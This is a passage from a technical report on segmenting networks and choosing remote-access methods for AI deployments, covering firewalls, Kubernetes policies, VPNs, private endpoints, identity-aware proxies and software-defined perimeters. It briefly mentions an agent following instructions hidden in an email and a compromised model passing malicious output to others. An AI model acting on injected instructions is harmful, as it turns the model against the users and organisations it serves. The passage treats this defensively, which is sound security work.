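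| Kubernetes NetworkPolicy | Labels on pods and namespaces, address ranges, ports | The network plugin ignores the policy, or a misspelt label matches nothing |
| Identity-based service mesh | Service identities backed by certificates; often web methods and paths | Some workloads have no proxy, or the mesh still accepts unauthenticated connections |

A subnet firewall is familiar and works with any machine, including old ones that cannot run extra software. It controls only the traffic that passes through it, so if the tool server and the vector database share a subnet, even a strict rule has no effect on connections between them. A machine with a second network connection can also carry traffic around the firewall. On firewalls that apply the first matching rule, a broad "allow" near the top overrides a "deny" further down for the same traffic.

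Cloud providers enforce security groups outside the virtual machine, so an intruder cannot turn them off just by controlling the machine. On Amazon's cloud, a rule can admit "members of the gateway group" instead of an address range, which saves the operator from editing it whenever a gateway moves. Amazon's security groups contain only "allow" rules, so a machine in two groups accepts whatever either one permits. A new group has a rule allowing all outbound traffic until someone removes it, and no security group can block queries to Amazon's own DNS resolver. On Microsoft's Azure, the default rules of the equivalent feature let all machines in a virtual network connect to each other, so "allow" rules alone do not restrict traffic between them.

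A host firewall runs on the machine it protects. It can block traffic between machines in the same subnet, and it still protects a laptop that leaves the office. It can often distinguish between programs, for example by letting the inference server's account connect to the model store while blocking other accounts on the same machine. CISA points out that such controls require software on every endpoint, which must be maintained and may be impossible to install on appliances or older equipment.

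Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. It places containers in pods, each with its own IP address, and administrators attach labels to the pods. Pod addresses change often, so a NetworkPolicy selects pods by label. This one protects the vector database:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: vector-db
spec:
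  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: vector-db
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: tool-server
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 6333
```

The policy applies to pods labeled `app: vector-db`. It allows connections on port 6333 from pods labeled `app: tool-server` in the same namespace, a named division of the cluster. It lists `Egress` but has no outbound rules, so the database cannot open outbound connections. If no policy selects a pod, the pod accepts traffic from anywhere in the cluster.

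Kubernetes stores these policies, but a separate component, the network plugin that connects the pods, has to enforce them. Some plugins, such as Flannel in its basic form, do not support policies. On a cluster that uses one, Kubernetes still accepts and lists the policy, but any pod can connect to the database. A misspelt label under the first `podSelector` has much the same effect, because the policy then protects no pods. The only reliable check is to attempt a connection that the policy forbids.

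The Cloud Security Alliance warns against treating labels as verified identity. Anyone who can create a pod in that namespace can label it `app: tool-server` and gain access to the database.

An identity-based service mesh deals with that problem. It sends traffic between services through small proxies, often one beside each workload, and gives each service a certificate. The proxies use mutual TLS, so the receiver can verify which service is calling. Many meshes can also read HTTP requests, so a rule could let the agent runtime read records from a tool server but not delete them, provided that the two actions use different HTTP methods or paths.

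Mutual TLS verifies a caller's identity but does not by itself restrict access. In Istio, a widely used mesh, a workload with no authorisation policy accepts every caller, and the default settings also accept connections without mutual TLS. The mesh's rules do not apply to a workload deployed without a proxy. Operators can cover some of these gaps by enforcing a NetworkPolicy underneath the mesh, so that a mistake in one layer does not open the connection.

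Maintaining the same list in several places creates work, and the copies tend to become inconsistent. Where it is available and practical, NSA recommends software-defined networking, in which a central controller distributes rules to the network equipment. It also warns that the controller becomes a priority target, since someone who controls it can disable the segmentation everywhere. NSA therefore advises restricting who can send commands to the controller, encrypting those commands and having both sides authenticate. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that, if the controller stops working, enforcement points continue with the last valid rules and never widen access because information is missing.

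### From observation to default deny

Before enforcing the new rules, the operator runs them in what CISA calls permissive mode, which allows connections that violate the rules but logs each one. If the inference server contacts an unlisted licence server every Sunday, the operator learns this from the log before the rules block the connection and cause an outage.

Some enforcement points have no log-only mode. The standard Kubernetes NetworkPolicy lacks one, although some plugins add it, and so do Amazon's security groups. In those cases, the operator can compare flow logs with the proposed list to see which connections the rules would have blocked. On an ordinary firewall, a temporary last rule that logs and allows all remaining traffic gives the same information.

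The operator must decide how to handle each unexpected connection. It may be a real dependency that the operator missed, in which case the list needs a new entry. It may also come from an old setting that someone can remove, or from an intruder. Agents make this harder because they choose tools as they work, so two weeks without an unexpected connection does not show that the list covers everything they will legitimately need. The Cloud Security Alliance advises reviewing what counts as normal after any change to an agent's model, prompt, tools or permissions. It also recommends maintaining a list of the tools and services that each agent may use, so that investigators can tell whether a connection is forbidden or the list is out of date.

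Enforcement can start with a small part of the system, such as one of several inference servers. The operator should decide beforehand who can reverse the change and what would justify reversing it. The Cloud Security Alliance's examples of such reasons include blocked critical traffic, failed health checks, unacceptable delays and the loss of monitoring data. If the trial goes well, the operator extends default deny to the rest of the segment and then moves to the next one.

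Observation mode needs an end date. An organisation that delays enforcement until the logs are completely clean may have a detailed map of its network for years and no segmentation. The first entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's table of failures is this kind of gap, in which segmentation exists in the design or on a diagram but not consistently on the systems. Temporary exceptions can also gradually undo segmentation, and the Alliance recommends that they expire by default.

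CISA describes how three unnamed agencies began segmenting their networks. One, which kept most of its systems on its own premises, first separated large areas such as servers and users, then moved to smaller segments, running each new policy in permissive mode and testing it with a pilot group. Another built segmentation into each application as it rebuilt the application in the cloud. A third, with many branch offices and remote workers, routed connections through an outside security provider. Once everyone had moved to the new route for a service, the agency disabled direct access to that service, except possibly for some older systems.

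Many AI deployments are new, so their operators' situation is most like that of the agency that was moving to the cloud. They can start with default deny and add each connection as the developers ask for it, which is much easier than discovering the dependencies of a system that has run for ten years. The agency with branch offices closed its old direct route, which other operators may forget to do. If an operator puts a gateway in front of a model but leaves that route open, callers can bypass the gateway.

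CISA's accounts include no measurements of what the agencies gained, and its guidance covers only planning. In July 2025, CISA said it planned a second, technical guide with detailed implementation scenarios, but that guide does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. CISA has released other related guidance in the meantime, including an April 2026 guide to zero trust for industrial equipment and a June guide to secure access service edge (SASE), a type of cloud service that combines networking and security. *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the June guide as helping agencies move away from an older perimeter model. For now, practitioners can find more operational detail in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance and in the Phase One and Phase Two guidelines that NSA (2026) released in January.

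### Evidence that segmentation limits lateral movement

The best argument for segmentation is that an intruder cannot attack a component over a path that the firewall blocks. The table of eight components is a very simple attack graph, a map of the moves open to an intruder, and it gives an exact answer for that network. More elaborate graphs can include known software flaws and stolen passwords. But any such graph is accurate only if the equipment enforces the rules as written, and many failures in practice happen because it does not.

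NSA uses the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target as its example. Criminals obtained login credentials from a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to the corporate network to monitor energy use and temperatures. They then installed malware on the payment systems and stole the details of about 40 million debit and credit cards. NSA cites public reporting that macrosegmentation could have prevented this, and adds that microsegmentation of the payment systems might have limited the damage.

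This is plausible, because a contractor who monitors temperatures has no need to connect to a cash register. But it is a judgement made with hindsight about a single company, and investigators cannot show what the same criminals would have done on a divided network. The criminals might have found a server with permission to reach both sides. The case still closely resembles AI deployments, in which an outside supplier's tool or agent may have a legitimate reason to be on the network but no reason to reach most of it.

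Dark Reading's *NSA's Zero-Trust Guidelines Focus on Segmentation* cites a survey by Akamai, which sells segmentation software. Organisations that had segmented most of their critical assets contained ransomware 11 hours faster than those that had segmented only one. The first group probably also has larger security teams and better monitoring, either of which could speed up its response. The 11-hour difference is therefore an association, and segmentation alone can't be expected to produce all of it.

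GAO's review is independent and recent, but it examined agencies' plans and did not compare breaches before and after the agencies adopted zero trust. A stronger test would have the same red team, a group hired to act as attackers, start from the same compromised machine before and after segmentation. The test would measure how many systems the team reached, how long it took and whether the defenders noticed. An operator can run this test on its own network, and the result will be more useful to it than an average across other companies.

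There is good reason to think segmentation works where operators enforce it, but much less basis for saying how much it helps in a typical organisation. The benefit also depends on which component the intruder takes over first, as the eight-component example shows.

### Why zero trust still needs segments

Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as moving defences away from static, network-based perimeters and towards users, assets and resources. Some readers of the zero trust literature conclude that network segments are out of date, because if every request needs authorisation anyway, dividing the network may look like a return to the old perimeter on a smaller scale.

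Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, make a version of this argument for systems in which several language models cooperate. One compromised model can pass malicious output to the next, and the models' abilities often exceed what their designers expected, so it is hard to say where a boundary should be. Liu and colleagues conclude that perimeter-based security is inadequate for such systems and that every tool call and every message between models should be verified.

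Their criticism is sound where a boundary confers trust on whatever is inside it. But the "perimeter-based" measures they have in mind include adversarial training, output filters and protected hardware, which are very different from a default-deny rule between two servers. Such a rule removes a connection that neither server needs. It need not imply that either server is trustworthy, and the remaining traffic can still be verified.

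Segmentation also works when identity checks fail. A rule that blocks an attacker's machine from reaching a service still holds if the attacker has taken over the system that issues access tokens. Such rules also protect older databases that cannot check identities properly.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends both identity-based admission, which controls who may start a session with a service, and network boundaries, which limit where an intruder can go after taking over a session, credential or machine. It says that software-defined perimeters, a form of identity-based admission, do not replace internal boundaries, even though it published the original specification for them. US government policy also calls for both. CISA notes that the 2022 memorandum that ordered federal agencies to adopt zero trust also told them to "meaningfully isolate environments" so that an intruder in one could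 not easily move to another.

*Kindervag book charts Zero Trust resilience in AI era* (Veloso, 2026) reports that a new book by John Kindervag, who coined the term "zero trust", applies a five-step zero trust model with an emphasis on segmentation and containing breaches. Illumio, the company behind the book, sells segmentation software and so has a commercial interest in promoting it, but the book still shows that Kindervag does not regard segmentation as obsolete.

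The objection is right about segments defined by fixed addresses. Their rules become hard to maintain when services move between clouds or exist for only a few minutes, and administrators under pressure respond by adding broad exceptions. For an agent that calls a tool in another company's cloud, a verified identity is usually a better basis for the rule than an address.

An agent that has followed instructions hidden in an email still presents a genuine certificate, so an identity check will accept it. But if the agent's segment has no route to the payroll database, the agent cannot connect to the database directly.

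## Choosing how legitimate users connect

In the eight-component example, clients may connect only to the AI gateway. The operator still has to decide how a laptop in a hotel or a script on a partner's server reaches that gateway.

Besides a VPN or a software-defined perimeter (SDP), operators commonly use a public endpoint, a private endpoint or an identity-aware proxy. Anyone on the internet can try to connect to a public endpoint, so the operator protects it with credentials and perhaps an allowlist of source addresses. A private endpoint, which cloud providers offer for their hosted services, gives such a service an address inside the customer's own network. An identity-aware proxy is reachable from the internet but forwards a request only after the user has logged in. Vendors often sell it as "zero trust network access".

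| Way in | What a stranger finds | What a user can reach after login | How unattended software authenticates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint with credentials and an allowlist | No reply if a firewall enforces the list; a certificate and an error if the gateway does | One service | API key or client certificate, sent from a fixed address |
| VPN | No reply from WireGuard; a login page on many commercial appliances | Anything from one port to the whole network, depending on the rules | A key or certificate stored on the machine |
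| Private endpoint | No usable route, once the operator has closed the public one | One cloud service | The identity that the cloud provider assigns to the workload |
| Identity-aware proxy | A hostname, a certificate and a login page | The applications that the policy lists for that user | A service account's token or a client certificate |
| SDP | Usually no reply | The services that the controller lists for that user | A key and certificate issued to the device |

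Many deployments need two of these connection methods. For example, employees might reach the gateway through an identity-aware proxy, while the gateway reaches a hosted model through a private endpoint.

### Public endpoints and address allowlists

With a public endpoint, the client connects over the internet to a public address. A firewall discards packets from sources not on the allowlist, and the gateway checks the client's API key. A script can connect this way as easily as a person's application can.

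The allowlist protects more if the firewall enforces it. A gateway that checks addresses itself has to accept the connection first, so a stranger can still exploit a flaw in its web software. If a load balancer or content delivery network stands in front, the firewall receives that proxy's address on every packet, and the caller's real address arrives in a web header such as `X-Forwarded-For`. Callers can forge that header, so the gateway should trust only the value its own proxy added, and the firewall should refuse connections that bypass the proxy.

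An attacker who forges a source IP address cannot complete the connection, because the replies go to the forged address. The bigger weakness of an address allowlist is that an address identifies a network rather than a person. If an office's guest Wi-Fi shares a public address with its staff network, the allowlist admits visitors too. Some mobile and home internet providers put many customers behind one address, and the addresses of home connections change. Programs on cloud platforms often send traffic from a shared pool of addresses, so an operator who lists the whole pool admits the platform's other customers.

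An allowlist is a poor substitute for credentials, but it is useful alongside them because a thief with a partner's API key would also have to send traffic from the partner's network.

### How a VPN works

VPN software adds a virtual network interface to the user's laptop. It encrypts each packet that the laptop sends through this interface and places the result inside an ordinary packet addressed to the VPN server. The server decrypts the original packet and forwards it into the private network.

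WireGuard, an open-source VPN, is the easiest to follow. Every machine has a private key and a matching public key. The administrator gives the server a list of the public keys to accept and the tunnel addresses each key's owner may use. Suppose the laptop has the tunnel address 10.8.0.7 and wants to reach the gateway at 10.0.2.15. WireGuard looks up the peer that handles that destination, which is the VPN server. The two machines exchange one message each way to prove that they hold their private keys and to agree on temporary encryption keys. The laptop then sends the encrypted packet to the server's public address. The server decrypts the packet and discards it unless the source address inside is 10.8.0.7, the only address listed for the laptop's key.

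A stranger who scans the server's WireGuard port gets no reply, because WireGuard answers only messages that show knowledge of the server's public key and come from a sender whose key is on the server's list. *Lightweight Security for Private Networks* (Djuitcheu, Sergeev and colleagues, 2025) puts WireGuard's code at about 4,000 lines, compared with more than 100,000 for IPsec implementations. WireGuard offers no choice of encryption methods, so administrators have fewer settings to get wrong.

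IPsec is an older family of protocols that many firewalls and routers support. Michaelides, Mucke and Henze (2025), in *Assessing the Latency of Network Layer Security in 5G Networks*, describe its two stages. The machines first authenticate each other with certificates or a shared secret and agree on keys, usually in two round trips. They then send the encrypted traffic. "Tunnel mode" encrypts the whole original packet, including its addresses, so an eavesdropper cannot tell which internal machine the laptop is contacting.

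Unattended software usually authenticates to a VPN with a key or certificate stored on disk. WireGuard has no built-in second factor, so anyone who copies the private key can connect as that machine. Each machine should have its own key, so that the administrator can block a stolen key by deleting the matching public key from the server without disconnecting the other machines.

### Admission to a subnet or to one service

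A VPN server can let a user reach a single port or an entire company. This is part of a WireGuard configuration on the laptop:

```ini
[Peer]
PublicKey = (the VPN server's public key)
Endpoint = vpn.example.com:51820
AllowedIPs = 10.0.2.15/32
```

The ending /32 means one address. If the administrator writes 10.0.0.0/16 instead, the laptop sends traffic for 65,536 addresses through the tunnel, including the inference server, the vector database and every tool server. An intruder on the laptop can then look for weak passwords and old software on all these machines without passing through the AI gateway.

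But `AllowedIPs` on the laptop only sets routes, and the laptop's user or malware with administrator rights can change it. On the server, `AllowedIPs` controls which source addresses the laptop may use but doesn't limit its destinations. A firewall rule has to do that by letting 10.8.0.7 connect to 10.0.2.15 on port 443 and dropping everything else from the tunnel. WireGuard runs without such a rule, so it is easy to forget.

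Djuitcheu and colleagues faced this problem in a German factory where outside suppliers connect to their own equipment to update and repair it. They warn that someone who takes over a supplier's tunnel could scan ports and send DNS queries to map the factory's network before stealing anything. In response, they limited each supplier's access to its authorised devices. However, they describe `AllowedIPs` in their sample configuration as restricted to one address, while the printed setting ends in /24, which covers 256 addresses.

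### Attacks on VPN appliances in 2025 and 2026

Many companies buy their VPN as an appliance, a device or virtual machine that often doubles as the firewall and exposes a login page to the internet. Attackers target these appliances because they connect directly to the private network.

CISA (2025) ordered US federal agencies on 25 September to find every Cisco ASA and Firepower device they operated, and to submit memory files for forensic analysis by the end of the next day. Attackers had exploited flaws in the web pages that these devices offer to VPN users, but CISA did not report how many devices were compromised. CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* (2025) describes one flaw that let attackers skip the check for a logged-in session and another in the code that handles file uploads.

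Three weeks later, CISA issued a directive about F5, whose BIG-IP products manage network traffic and can also act as VPN gateways. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) reports that attackers linked to a foreign state stole part of the BIG-IP source code and information about its vulnerabilities from F5. This could make future attacks on F5's customers easier.

Installing updates promptly would have prevented some of the attacks in 2026. Palo Alto Networks released updates on 13 May for a flaw that let outsiders open sessions on its GlobalProtect VPN, and federal agencies had until 1 June to deal with it, according to the training organisation SANS. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto's threat research team, watched an attacker try the flaw in June. The attacker opened sessions on only a small portion of the probed devices, and the team saw no movement into the networks behind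 them. By October, five months after the update was released, ransomware groups were using the same flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *Ransomware Gangs Exploit GlobalProtect VPN Flaw* (2026).

In other cases, no update was available. Constantin (2026), in *A Qilin ransomware affiliate exploited a Check Point VPN zero-day*, reports that attackers began using a flaw in Check Point's VPN on 7 May, about a month before the company patched it, and that a ransomware group's affiliate hit dozens of organisations. In October, the security company Volexity found that a fully updated Ivanti Connect Secure appliance had been compromised. Adair (2026), in *A Series of Unauthenticated Events*, explains that the attackers combined several flaws to gain complete control without logging in. The attacks had started on 3 October, ten days before Ivanti released its first patches. Greig (2026), in *CISA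 warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited*, counts this as the sixth exploited Ivanti flaw of the year and reports that the attackers' apparent aims included stealing credentials, copying data and altering logs. Kovacs (2026), in *Ivanti Patches Two More Zero-Days Exploited in Connect Secure Attack Chain*, reports that the company had fixed two more flaws used in the same attacks by 2 November.

The largest case involved stolen credentials rather than a new flaw. CISA (2026) warned on 18 June that credentials for about 74,000 Fortinet firewalls and VPN gateways had leaked. The count was 86,644 a day later, according to The Hacker News (2026). It also cites an analysis by the security company SOCRadar, in which generic administrator accounts and built-in system accounts made up 63% of the stolen credentials. CISA told owners to end all sessions, reset passwords, require phishing-resistant multifactor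 login, and make the management interface unreachable from the internet.

Multifactor login can fail too. In November, CISA listed a SonicWall flaw that lets attackers bypass multifactor login, after reports of possible exploitation (The Hacker News, *CISA Flags SonicWall SonicOS MFA Bypass Flaw Amid Reports of Possible Exploitation*, 2026). The flaw affects SAML, a standard that lets an appliance rely on a separate login service, so a company could be exposed even if it ran that service perfectly.

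Old appliances are a particular problem because their makers no longer fix them. CSO Online's *CISA gives federal agencies 18 months to purge unsupported edge devices* (2026) reports on a February directive covering VPN gateways, firewalls and routers. A company planning to put its AI gateway behind an existing VPN should first check the appliance's support date.

### When a VPN is good enough

A VPN can still be a reasonable choice despite these cases. They don't show how many well-run VPNs came to no harm, and an identity-aware proxy also runs internet-facing software that can have flaws. Several of the attacks exploited login pages and other web features. A plain WireGuard server has no web pages, and anyone without an accepted key can reach very little of its code.

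Narrow routing also limits what an intruder gains from a stolen VPN session. If the tunnel leads only to port 443 on the AI gateway, and the gateway still requires its own credentials, the intruder has about as much access as any stranger has to a public endpoint. This arrangement is reasonable for a company that already has a VPN and a small team to run it.

The Ivanti case limits this argument, because an attacker who controls the VPN device can ignore or rewrite the rules on it. The rule that confines VPN users to the gateway therefore has to be on a separate firewall behind the device. The gateway should also not accept the passwords that people type into the VPN's login page, since the attacker may be collecting them. With both measures in place, a patched VPN is adequate for most internal uses of AI, but a VPN that gives users access to the whole network is inadequate however quickly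 its owner patches it.

### Private endpoints for hosted models

Many organisations use models hosted by a cloud provider, such as those on Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. By default, the customer's application reaches the model at a public address. A private endpoint gives the service an additional address inside the customer's cloud network, such as 10.0.6.20. The network's private DNS returns that address for the provider's usual hostname, so the application needs no new code. Requests travel over the provider's network, and the provider still checks the application's credentials.

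Prompts and answers then stay off the public internet between the application and the provider. The application's subnet also no longer needs an internet connection to use the model, which is often the more valuable result. The operator can remove that connection, so an intruder on the application loses an easy way to send data out. The provider still runs the model and processes every prompt, and other connections stay as they were. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search*, make a similar point about their laboratory's assistant, which runs its model on site but still sends search queries to outside services.

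A private endpoint adds a route without removing the public one. If someone steals the application's API key, they can use it from anywhere through the public address, and the private endpoint will have no effect on them. The main clouds close that route in different ways:

| Cloud | Private route | How to close the public route |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A PrivateLink interface endpoint for Bedrock | The public address serves all customers and stays up. A policy on the account's identities can deny requests that did not come through the named endpoint |
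| Microsoft Azure | A private endpoint for the customer's own Azure OpenAI resource | Set public network access to "Disabled" on that resource |
| Google Cloud | A Private Service Connect endpoint for Google's APIs | Put the project inside a VPC Service Controls perimeter, which rejects requests from outside it |

To confirm that this has worked, the operator should send a request with a valid credential from an outside machine and check that the provider refuses it. A port scan cannot confirm this, because the provider's public address may answer anyway. The operator should also look up the hostname from inside the private network. If the lookup returns a public address, the application is either still using the public route or about to stop working.

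On all three clouds, software can authenticate with an identity that the provider attaches to its virtual machine or container. The provider issues temporary credentials for that identity, so there is no permanent key in a configuration file for someone to steal. A private endpoint does not help an employee at home, whose laptop is outside the cloud network and needs another way in.

### Identity-aware proxies

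An identity-aware proxy makes users log in before they can reach the application. When an employee opens the company's assistant, DNS returns the proxy's public address. The proxy sends the browser to the company's login service, which checks the employee's password and second factor and returns a signed token. The proxy verifies the token, applies the company's access policy and forwards the request to the AI gateway. In many products, a connector program inside the private network opens the connection to the proxy, so the company's firewall needs no inbound rule.

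The laptop never gets an address on the private network, so an intruder on it cannot scan the inference server or the vector database. The intruder can still use the assistant under the employee's account, because the browser already has a valid session.

The proxy normally passes the employee's identity to the gateway in a header. The gateway should verify the proxy's signature on that header and accept connections only from the proxy or its connector. Otherwise, anyone who reaches the gateway by another path can impersonate any employee by forging the header.

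A script cannot complete a browser login or approve a prompt on a phone, so the operator creates a service account for it, and the script authenticates with a token or a client certificate. These accounts usually have no second factor, so their tokens should expire quickly and give access to only one application.

Some products sold as "zero trust network access" install a tunnel on the laptop, and an administrator can give that tunnel a rule for a whole subnet, which makes it much like an ordinary VPN. Buyers should therefore check how a product works instead of relying on its label. They should also check who runs the proxy, because an outside company that decrypts the traffic to inspect it can read employees' prompts.

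Strangers can still find the proxy's login page and attack the software behind it. An SDP can hide the page by not responding until it receives a valid cryptographic packet, but each user's device then needs special client software.

### How much delay a tunnel adds

Djuitcheu and colleagues measured average round-trip times over the factory's private 5G network of 7.81 milliseconds (ms) without a VPN, 10.04 ms with WireGuard and 10.70 ms with IPsec. Michaelides and colleagues, who ran all their test components on one computer, found that IPsec was faster, adding about 0.055 ms of delay compared with 0.26 ms for WireGuard. Djuitcheu and colleagues cite that experiment as favouring WireGuard, but its figures for user traffic show less delay with IPsec. Which protocol is faster evidently depends on the set-up, and the difference is too small to decide which one to use for an AI system.

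A VPN tunnel adds little delay compared with the model itself. Epoch AI, a research group, timed how long OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took to produce its first token (a word or piece of a word) with reasoning turned off. It took 1.32 seconds with a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds with about 850,000. A new encrypted connection needs around three round trips before an answer can begin. WireGuard adds 2.23 ms to each, or about 7 ms in total, which is half a percent of the shorter wait. Local models can be slower still. On a Mac Studio, the fastest models that Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut tested needed about 19 seconds to answer a 64,000-token prompt and 65 seconds for one twice as long.

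Mutual TLS also adds little overhead. Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, sent requests to a test server that waited 200 ms before each reply. Mutual TLS raised the 99th-percentile response time, within which 99% of requests finished, by at most 3%. It raised processor and memory use by up to 100%, but without it the programs used only about a tenth of a processor core at 3,200 requests a second.

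Service meshes varied far more, increasing response time by between 8% for Istio Ambient and 166% for standard Istio, whose proxies also parse each web request. Standard Istio added 0.38 seconds at 3,200 requests a second. That would be noticeable next to GPT-6 Sol's 1.32 seconds, but few internal assistants receive nearly that much traffic.

Tunnels also reduce throughput. In the factory, downloads ran at up to 600 megabits per second without a VPN and fell to about 340 with WireGuard at one common packet size, though smaller packets did better. This hardly matters for prompts, since even 128,000 tokens of English text come to roughly half a megabyte, but a 60-gigabyte file of model weights would take about 24 minutes to download instead of 13. An old home router may be slower still. *Performance Analysis of OpenVPN on a Consumer Grade Router* (2025) attributes the delay in OpenVPN, another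 popular VPN, to encryption and to copying each packet several times within the machine.

Distance can also cause delays that users notice. If an employee in Singapore has to reach a model in Singapore through a VPN server in London, each round trip covers more than 40,000 kilometres and takes at least 200 ms, even at the speed of light in optical fibre. A second VPN server near the model fixes this.

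The other is a timeout. The largest Qwen model that Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut tested took 162 seconds to answer a 128,000-token prompt, and at least 150 of those seconds passed before the first token. By default, nginx, a widely used proxy, closes the connection if the server sends nothing for 60 seconds. The user would get an error even though the model was working normally, so the operator should raise this limit on every proxy along the path.

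### Recommendations for four cases

Since the delay is small in nearly every case, the choice depends mostly on who the users are. An operator who manages the users' devices can install keys, certificates and client software on them. The operator doesn't manage a partner's devices, but the partner can usually provide a fixed address or maintain a certificate. Members of the public can do neither, so a public API has to rely on credentials and limits at the gateway.

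For the home server, a VPN also keeps strangers from delaying the owner's requests. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut's Mac Studio set-up did not process requests in parallel, and on a similar machine, a single long prompt from a stranger could keep the owner waiting for a minute or more.

Administrators should have a separate route in all four cases, with its own credentials, even where ordinary users connect over the public internet.

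| Case | Way in | Unattended software | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher with a home server | WireGuard, with one forwarded port on the router and the model listening only on the tunnel address. If the internet provider shares one address among customers, a VPN service with a relay | A separate key for each device | Scan the home address from a phone on mobile data; delete the keys of lost devices |
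| A company's internal assistant | An identity-aware proxy in front of the AI gateway. A patched VPN that leads only to the gateway is a good alternative where one already exists | Service accounts with short-lived tokens | Try to reach the gateway without the proxy, and the inference server from a VPN laptop |
| A partner-only model | A private endpoint if the partner uses the same cloud. Otherwise, a public endpoint with a firewall-enforced allowlist and a client certificate for each partner. An SDP if the partner's staff connect from changing addresses and the model justifies the extra work | The partner's certificate or cloud identity | Ask who else shares the partner's address; set an end date for each partner's access |
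| A public API | A public endpoint with API keys and usage limits. Customers can choose an allowlist for their own keys | API keys or short-lived tokens | Confirm that only the gateway has a public address |

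## Building a software-defined perimeter in front of a model

An address allowlist works for a partner whose traffic always comes from one office, but not for one whose engineer connects from a different hotel every week. A software-defined perimeter (SDP) can admit that engineer without opening the model's port to everyone. It uses single packet authorization (SPA), which keeps the port closed until the engineer's laptop sends a packet that only the holder of a secret key could have made, then opens it briefly to the laptop's address.

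The Cloud Security Alliance published the current specification, *Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Specification v2.0*, on 10 March 2022. A 2021 draft is also in circulation and differs from the final text in several details of the SPA packet. *软件定义边界（SDP）标准规范 2.0* (Garbis, Koilpillai and colleagues, 2022), the Chinese edition of the final text, presents its message formats as examples rather than a fixed standard. Products from different vendors may therefore not work together, and an operator will usually need to get the client, gateway and controller from one supplier.

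### Controller, hosts and gateway

The initiating host is the device or program that requests a connection, such as the engineer's laptop or an agent runtime. The accepting host stands in front of a service and drops all traffic except what the controller has approved. An accepting host that protects other machines is called an SDP gateway. The controller authenticates users, checks their devices and decides which services each user may reach. In NIST's terms, the controller is the policy decision point and the accepting host is the policy enforcement point.

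A model usually needs both an SDP gateway and an AI gateway. The SDP gateway controls whether a user's laptop can open a connection, and the AI gateway checks the requests that arrive over it. Control messages and user data travel over separate channels, so prompts don't pass through the SDP controller.

### Onboarding

The operator first sets up the controller and connects it to the services that verify users and issue certificates. The other components must be able to reach the controller, usually over the internet, so it also does not respond until it receives a valid SPA packet.

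The next step is to configure the SDP gateway with its own SPA keys, a certificate and the controller's address. The gateway then connects to the controller, authenticates and receives the list of services it protects. Each client laptop or server is then given similar settings. A client is onboarded once but must authenticate for every later session.

Garbis and colleagues require the certificates to come from the organisation's own certificate authority or from one created for the SDP. Browsers trust a long list of public authorities, and an attacker who compromised any of them could forge a certificate for the gateway. A private authority also does not need to publish its certificates in the public transparency logs, where a stranger could find the gateway's hostname.

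### One request from a hotel

Suppose the laptop's traffic leaves the hotel from the public address 203.0.113.50, and the SDP gateway is at 198.51.100.20. As before, the AI gateway is at 10.0.2.15, port 443, and the inference server is at 10.0.4.12, port 8000.

1. The laptop sends an SPA packet to the controller. If the packet is valid, the controller accepts a connection from the laptop and the two set up mutual TLS. The engineer then logs in with a password and a second factor.
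2. The controller works out which services the engineer may use. In this case there is only one, the model's API. It doesn't send the list to the laptop yet.
3. The controller tells the SDP gateway to expect the laptop. Its message contains an identifier for the device, a session ID, the secrets needed to check the laptop's SPA packets, and the IDs of the permitted services.
4. The laptop now receives its list, which gives the SDP gateway's address and port and a 256-bit ID for the model's API. The gateway is ready by this point, so the laptop cannot call too early.
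5. The laptop sends an SPA packet to the SDP gateway, which checks it and opens a port to 203.0.113.50.
6. The laptop connects to that port, and the two sides set up mutual TLS.
7. The laptop requests the model's API by its ID. The SDP gateway confirms that the controller listed this service for the laptop, then opens its own connection to 10.0.2.15, port 443.
8. The prompt travels over both connections to the AI gateway, which checks the engineer's API key and forwards the request to the inference server. The answer returns the same way.

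The laptop never has a route to the inference server. The AI gateway receives only the SDP gateway's address, so it still needs the engineer's API key or a user token.

An SPA packet opens a connection, which can carry many requests. An agent that calls the model 50 times can send all 50 requests over one connection if its software keeps it open.

After login, the controller can still end the session or make the user authenticate again if the device changes location or no longer meets security requirements, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's 2021 draft.

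Mutual TLS proves that the connecting machine holds a private key whose certificate has neither expired nor been revoked, but a thief could have copied that key from the user's laptop. Garbis and colleagues therefore also require checks on user devices, such as whether approved antivirus software is running. They make these checks optional for controllers and gateways, which the organisation manages itself. Malware with administrator rights may still be able to report that an infected laptop is healthy.

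### Where to put the accepting host

The specification describes six deployment models, four of which suit a model server. The other two carry traffic between clients, as in voice calls and chat.

| Deployment model | What the operator installs | When it suits a model server | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client to gateway | A client on each device and a gateway in front of the servers | Most cases, since the inference server needs no changes | The SDP does not encrypt traffic behind the gateway |
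| Client to server | A client on each device and accepting-host software on the server | One valuable model on one machine | An intruder who controls the server also controls the software that guards it |
| Server to server | SDP software on both servers | An agent runtime that calls a model in another cloud | Every new server needs onboarding |
| Gateway to gateway | A gateway at each site | A partner's office with many machines that cannot run a client | The model's side may be unable to tell the partner's machines apart |

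A client-to-gateway deployment is the best starting point for the partner's engineer. The connection from the SDP gateway to the AI gateway has only the protection the application already provides, which here is ordinary TLS on port 443. If the operator pointed the SDP gateway directly at an inference server that uses unencrypted HTTP, anyone who could monitor the internal network could read the prompts.

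The rules from the eight-component example still apply behind the SDP gateway. A firewall should let the SDP gateway connect to the AI gateway and the controller and send logs to monitoring, but block it from the model store.

### What each field in the packet does

The gateway has to verify that an SPA packet is genuine, recent and not a copy. The final text lengthens the client ID and drops the counter, but keeps most of the draft's other fields.

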